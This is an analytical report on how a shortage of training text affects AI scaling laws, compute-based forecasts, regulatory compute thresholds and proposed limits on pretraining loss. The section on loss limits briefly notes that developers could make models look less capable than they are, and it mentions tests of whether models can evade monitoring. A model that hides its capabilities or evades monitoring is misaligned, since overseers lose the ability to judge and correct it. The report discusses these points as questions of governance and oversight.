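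The change of emphasis is notable because Kaplan and McCandlish co-wrote the 2020 paper that made scaling laws widely known. The claim is that the size of a single training run no longer determines how good a model is. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning.

These statements support half of what the AI100 panel concluded. Better methods have mattered more than larger runs, at least at Anthropic, but they also lowered pretraining loss, so they did not simply replace pretraining.

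The limit of 10^26 operations also puts a rough upper bound on how much text these models processed. By the earlier estimates, a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have processed at most 18 trillion tokens, and a sparse model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proportions at most 106 trillion. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of its dataset. If it had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, as Reflection did for Beam, those totals would amount to about 1.3 and 8 epochs. With a tenth of the compute, even the sparse model would need only 2.5 epochs.

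Most of these cases are within the range where experiments found repeated text to be nearly as good as new text. Claude models could therefore have kept improving without any unusual solution to data scarcity, because their training runs were too small to require one. For the same reason, their improvement does not refute the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that a single run would use up the effective stock of text at about 5 × 10^28 operations, at least 500 times as many as these runs used.

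### Better data or better models

By "algorithmic progress", companies usually mean anything that achieves the same result with less compute, which can include better training data. The share that comes from data matters for the data limit, because an improved optimiser works on any text, while a developer can select the best pages from a fixed collection only so many times before the gains run out.

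Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of data and training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for training an open model. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and cover the architecture, optimiser and training settings. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which contains text that a trained classifier selected from a much larger crawl. Patel and Han then trained models using combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, at several compute budgets up to 10^19 operations.

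The models were compared on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Comparing their loss on one fixed text would have favored models whose training data resembled that text. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so runs were repeated with different random seeds.

At 10^19 operations, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and improvements in model recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. Separate effects for data and recipes, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a newer dataset helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one.

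If the effects of data and models multiply, together they are equivalent to 44 times as much compute over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Data accounts for about 1.5 times a year and models for 1.24. This is somewhat below the estimate of 2.5 times a year that Villalobos and colleagues cited, but well inside its wide interval.

The experiment shows only the value of better text, because even OpenWebText, the oldest and smallest dataset, was large enough for a single pass. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations needs about 5.8 billion tokens, and OpenWebText contains about 9 billion. A developer who wanted to train on 18 trillion tokens would have to repeat it about 2,000 times. For large runs, the size of the newer datasets is therefore a major advantage that the factor of 12 does not include.

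Patel and Han expect their result to change with scale in other ways. A small model has little capacity to waste, so it benefits a lot from careful selection, while a large one may learn from mediocre text without much harm. A large run would also have to repeat strictly selected text dozens of times, the same trade-off between selection and repetition that Goyal and colleagues found in image models. The factor for model recipes is probably too low a measure of their importance, because many changes since 2019 were meant to make very large runs possible. Mixture-of-experts designs, and methods that keep long runs stable, bring little benefit at 10^19 operations.

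The result therefore doesn't justify concluding that data is responsible for two thirds or more of the progress at the frontier. It does show that developers got far more from public web text in 2025 than in 2019, which helps explain how pretraining could improve despite a limited supply. It is less clear whether this can continue. Patel and Han warn that the main source of progress would stall if selection reached its limits and generated text did not help enough, but they did not test generated text and say they have no particular reason to expect such a stall. AI systems may also soon speed up the work of choosing better data, since it largely involves training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

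### Why the loss curves do not reveal a data limit

None of the disclosures includes the number of unique tokens or epochs used to train a model. OpenAI also gives no compute figures with its losses, so its curve cannot show how much extra compute lowered the loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The formula that predicted GPT-4's loss applied to models trained with the same methods, but OpenAI had almost four years between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra to change its methods and data as well as its compute. Any of these changes could have lowered the loss.

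An outsider could not tell from compute figures alone whether a developer was repeating text. In the earlier example of a developer with 1.34 trillion tokens, the predicted losses with fresh and repeated text differed by only 0.003 after a tenfold increase in compute, too little for an outsider to distinguish the two runs by their losses. The difference grows to 0.011 after a hundredfold increase and 0.025 after a thousandfold one, but by then improvements in method would probably hide it. A developer's published loss curve could keep falling even if the developer were repeating most of its text and getting less from each additional operation than it would with new text.

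A flat curve would be just as hard to interpret. Loss can stay the same because a company reuses an old base model, as seems to have happened in 2024, or because the loss has reached the floor set by the unpredictability of the text. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the difficulties with his measure. According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's argument, a developer can also raise a base model's loss without making the finished model worse, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding other training objectives.

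Showing that a frontier developer had become data-bound would require models trained with the same method at several compute budgets, with the number of unique tokens fixed in one series and increasing in another. Muennighoff and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with up to 9.3 × 10^21 operations. Frontier developers may well have run larger ones to plan their own training, but they have not published them.

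## How a data limit changes predictions made from compute

Outsiders can often estimate how much compute a frontier developer used, but they rarely know how much distinct text it had. Forecasters and regulators therefore use rules that infer a model's capabilities from its training compute. Most of these rules assume that distinct text grows with compute. When it doesn't, the size of the error depends on which scaling law for repeated text is correct.

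### Three curves for the return to compute

A developer with unlimited fresh text can follow the Chinchilla allocation rule. With the best N and D for each budget, both shrinking terms of the law fall as the same power of C, which leaves

L = E + K/C^k, where k = αβ/(α + β)

and K is a constant. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes such laws as unusually compact, and they make forecasting easy because compute is the only input. With the corrected Chinchilla fit, k is 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, however large the budget already is.

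If repeated text counts as discounted fresh text, the curve flattens towards a floor. In the effective-data law of Muennighoff and colleagues, the caps on effective data and effective parameters keep the loss above

E + A/[N_U(1 + P*)]^α + B/[U(1 + R*)]^β.

The curve approaches this floor gradually. For a model of fixed size, 1% more compute increases effective data by 0.88% at four epochs, 0.56% at 16 and 0.29% at 32, and the gain keeps shrinking with more epochs but stays positive.

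A repetition penalty gives the curve a minimum. Chai and Xiong use a penalty of the form Gz^p, where G and p are fitted constants and z = (R − 1)N/U. When R is well above 1, z is close to ND/U², or C/(6U²), so the penalty grows with compute however the developer divides it. Setting the derivatives with respect to N and D to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β = pGz^p.

At this point, the benefit of 1% more parameters or 1% more tokens exactly equals the added penalty, and further compute raises the loss. Solving for the budget gives

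C_max ∝ U^(2p/(p + k)).

The exception is training an ever larger model for a single pass over the data, which carries no penalty. A developer who reaches the minimum loss can also stop there, in which case an outsider would see the loss level off rather than rise.

### The ceiling on useful compute

Chai and Xiong's fitted surface gives estimates of this minimum for small datasets. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss is for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes 6 × 164 million × 5.3 × 0.5 billion, or about 2.6 × 10^18, operations. The table compares such compute ceilings with the compute for a single pass at 25 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for fresh text in their fit.

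| Unique tokens | Best model and epochs | Ceiling on useful compute | One compute-optimal pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 164 million; 5.3 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 6.0 × 10^16 | 43 |
| 1 billion | 297 million; 5.6 | 9.9 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 41 |
| 1.5 billion | 361 million; 6.1 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 5.4 × 10^17 | 37 |

The ceiling in the last row is probably too low, because the best model there was the largest in the experiment. In the other two rows, doubling the text raises the ceiling 3.8-fold. The formula for C_max gives 3.5-fold with Chai and Xiong's constants. Roughly, twice the text allows four times the compute, because a developer who keeps the same number of epochs and tokens per parameter doubles both N and D.

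Even the ceiling for 1 billion tokens may be too low, since the team's own 2-billion-parameter model still improved with almost five times as much compute.

Applying the rule to frontier datasets is only an illustration, since it means extrapolating to more than 10,000 times as much text. With 13.7 trillion unique tokens, as Reflection had for Beam, the ceiling would be about 3 × 10^26 operations if it grows as U^1.8 and 2 × 10^27 if it grows as U². With 100 trillion tokens, it would be between 10^28 and 10^29. Beam took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so on these figures Reflection could have used roughly 100 times as much compute before reaching the lower estimate of the ceiling.

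Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, and a better recipe raises the ceiling considerably. In the formula, the ceiling scales as G^(−1/(p + k)), so a 70% cut in the penalty, which Lovelace and colleagues achieved with stronger weight decay, would raise it about 2.8-fold. Kim and colleagues' results suggest a larger increase. With tuned weight decay on 200 million tokens, their loss was still falling at 1.4 billion parameters and eight epochs, or 1.3 × 10^19 operations. That is about 30 times the ceiling of 4 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^17 that the table gives when scaled down to 200 million tokens. Their largest ensemble still gained from about ten times more compute than that run. The ceiling therefore depends on both the dataset and the recipe, and a forecaster who treats it as a fixed limit on compute will probably set it too low.

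### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem with such mappings in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments used statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that the relationships in these models reflected decisions people had made under the old policies, and that people would decide differently under new ones. In a standard example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but if a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect higher prices, and the link between inflation and unemployment weakens.

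The relationship between compute and capability was also fitted to results from years when developers could match more compute with more text. When text runs short, they repeat it, change the size of their models, generate new text or use their compute for something else, and each response changes how much another unit of compute improves capability. Lucas was concerned with changes in policy, but his reasoning applies to any change in the conditions under which a relationship was fitted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that scaling laws are empirical regularities, which may not hold at levels of compute or data beyond current experience.

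A data limit can change the slope even without any chip policy. The table applies the corrected Chinchilla fit and the two discounts of the effective-data law to the earlier example of a developer with 1.34 trillion unique tokens.

| Increase in compute | Fall in loss with fresh text | Fall in loss with fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times the starting budget | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 10 to 100 times | 0.035 | 0.027 |
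| 100 to 1,000 times | 0.023 | 0.010 |

By the last row, the return to compute is about 40% of what a forecast that assumes fresh text would give, even though the developer can buy as many chips as before.

Scaling laws that treat model size and unique text as separate inputs should predict better under a data limit than a curve based on compute alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, lists data as an input to capability in addition to effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Measuring capability independently of compute also helps. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale without assuming how capability depends on time or training compute, so forecasters can use it to check whether the slope of capability against compute has changed.

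### Two developers lose half their compute

Suppose two developers each have a compute budget of 5.9 × 10^26 operations, 1,000 times Chinchilla's. One has plenty of fresh text and is compute-bound, while the other has 1.34 trillion unique tokens and is close to data-bound. A regulation on chips then halves the compute of both.

| | Compute-bound | Data-bound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the full budget | 1.863 | 1.888 |
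| Loss with half the budget | 1.869 | 1.889 |
| Increase caused by the rule | 0.0060 | 0.0014 |

The same rule harms the compute-bound developer about four times as much. Under a penalty law the difference could be even larger, because a developer with more than twice the useful amount of compute would lose nothing from the cut.

An observer who knows only the compute figures could easily give the rule too much credit. In a hypothetical case, the data-bound developer previously had 100 times Chinchilla's budget and was about to move to 1,000 times when the rule limited it to 500. A fresh-text forecast predicts that loss would have fallen by 0.023 without the rule, but it falls by 0.008. The rule caused only about a tenth of this 0.015 shortfall, and the lack of text caused the rest. The observer attributes all of it to the rule and concludes that the rule worked two and a half times as well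 as expected.

An observer could also wrongly conclude that chip rules don't work after seeing almost no difference between the data-bound developer's models with full and half compute budgets. That comparison is a poor guide to how the same rule would affect a developer with plenty of text. To separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the data limit, an observer needs a comparison with a developer who has a similar supply of text but no chip restriction, or at least the number of unique tokens used to train each model.

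Real trends are harder to interpret than this example because several things change at once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on its capability index to April 2024, and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's measure of task length in October 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI notes that developers scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months. If a chip rule had been introduced in that period, progress would have sped up at the same time for reasons unrelated to the rule.

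### Forecasts from compute trends

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI agents complete with 50% success. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published that November, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

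g_Y = ε(g_C + r g_E),

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of training and experimental compute, r is the return to experiments, and ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both compute and time horizons had grown at steady rates, so the team inferred that ε had been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

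Using OpenAI's spending projections, the team estimated that agents would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the estimated delay was seven years. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute, which would shorten the delays.

A data limit would add a delay even if compute kept growing at its old rate, because it would lower ε. The team estimates that ε is 0.454 and that algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the time horizon doubles about every 6.6 months. As an illustration, if a shortage of text cut ε to 40% of its value, the ratio in the last row of the slope table, the doubling time would rise to almost 17 months. If only extra training compute lost some of its value and better algorithms kept all of theirs, the doubling time would be about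 ten months. But a data limit could also slow algorithmic progress, because much of that progress may come from better datasets, as the experiment by Patel and Han suggests.

Whitfill and colleagues' test of whether ε is constant shows a small version of the problem. They compared time horizons with training compute for models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales the relationship was close to a straight line, but it levelled off at the top. One explanation they offer is that Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that would have given the same loss under compute-optimal training. A single slope then explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%.

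According to the corrected Chinchilla fit, with 15 trillion training tokens for each model, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters takes 8.8 times as much compute but lowers the loss as much as a 28-fold increase in compute along the compute-optimal path. Going from 70 to 405 billion takes 5.8 times as much compute and lowers the loss as much as about a ninefold increase along that path. Increasing only the model size was a better use of compute in the first step than in the second because the smallest model was far too small for its dataset.

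Some curvature remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε decline with compute, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. They consider their main results a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish. The evidence comes from only two model families, which is too little to say by how much.

The assumption about data is harder to see in simpler rules. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* says it cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, but still extrapolates that training an AI to complete tasks that take a person 100 years would need around 10^35 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would process about 580,000 trillion tokens, almost 200 times the upper estimate for all the text on the web.

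### Legal thresholds

Regulators use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize. Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU AI Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk, a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The US AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that the government later abandoned, used 10^26 to define "controlled models". Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

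A repeated token takes as many operations as a new one, so a developer short of data can cross a compute threshold without producing a more capable model. In the two-developer example, the run with 5.9 × 10^26 operations and 1.34 trillion unique tokens reaches the same loss as a run on fresh text with about 5 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would cover the first run and miss the second. This error is probably rare for now, because runs of about 10^26 operations do not yet require heavy repetition.

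Capable models that fall below the threshold are a more pressing problem. Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes reinforcement learning, which is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. In a reply, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Even so, a threshold of 10^26 would miss some models that advanced the frontier.

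A shortage of text may widen this gap by encouraging methods whose compute regulators do not count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU Act, and that compute was then a reasonable proxy for capability. Developers now also use distillation, generated text and reasoning training, and regulatory frameworks often leave out some of the compute involved. The omitted compute is fairly small for paraphrased text. Generating 8 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 1.3% of the EU threshold. Distillation from a frontier model is a larger omission, because the student model benefits from the frontier model's training run but its compute total excludes that run.

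### Limits on loss

A limit on loss would avoid the problem with repeated tokens, because loss measures the result of training rather than the computation used. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

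Measuring how close each company's models are to a fixed limit would require a common unit, such as bits per byte. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so Anthropic would appear closer to any fixed limit if loss were measured per token.

A limit on loss does not constrain a developer whose loss is already near the floor set by its supply of text. More compute barely lowers that loss, but reinforcement learning can still improve the developer's models. Kaplan lists three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, and Faisal quotes his view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, not an upper one. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Such a limit might also push developers towards smaller base models with heavier, and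 possibly less safe, training afterwards.

Developers could also raise a model's loss to make it look less capable than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be very capable. Repeated training on scarce text is a less contrived method, because Ni and colleagues found that it can improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions while worsening its loss on new text.

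Larsen and colleagues also worry about methods that developers discover under a limit but do not use, since a company that later broke the limit could catch up quickly. A data shortage can similarly lead to sudden progress, because a better training recipe or a new dataset can allow a developer to benefit from compute that previously brought almost nothing.

On balance, Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, especially alongside restrictions on algorithmic progress. They think the limit would slow development and that others could build on it. Kaplan prefers a combination of capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with auditors working inside the companies. A shortage of text would affect these measures less, because none of them depends on pretraining loss.

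### What else compute pays for

These examples all concern pretraining, but developers also use their chips for experiments, reinforcement learning, generating text and serving users. If those uses remain productive, a data limit in pretraining need not lower the total value of compute by much. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute.

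Their model gives a rough estimate of how much of compute's contribution to longer time horizons comes from experiments. With r at about 0.95, an estimate they cite, the share is nearly half. It is about a quarter in another version of the model, where human researchers also limit progress. So a quarter to a half of the contribution would remain even if extra training compute became worthless, provided that better algorithms still helped on the same text.

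In the two-developer example, the data-bound developer would probably have moved its spare compute from extra epochs to experiments or reinforcement learning before any chip rule took effect. Halving its chips would then reduce the compute for that work, and the increase of 0.0014 in pretraining loss would greatly understate the damage.

Compute used after training also raises measured capability. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that letting agents use more compute changes which tasks they can solve and how fast frontier capability appears to advance. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for generated tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

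Generated text can raise the limit on how much pretraining compute is useful. That limit grows roughly as the square of the amount of unique text, so generated documents worth as much as doubling the dataset would quadruple the limit. But so far, the best evidence for gains of that size comes from small models.

The returns to reinforcement learning are harder to project. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning's recent contribution may be a one-time boost, as developers raised it from a small share of compute to about the scale of pretraining. If so, it moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The gains may also be uneven. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not trained for such conditions. *The Economics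 of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether a developer gains more than it loses by moving compute there from pretraining.
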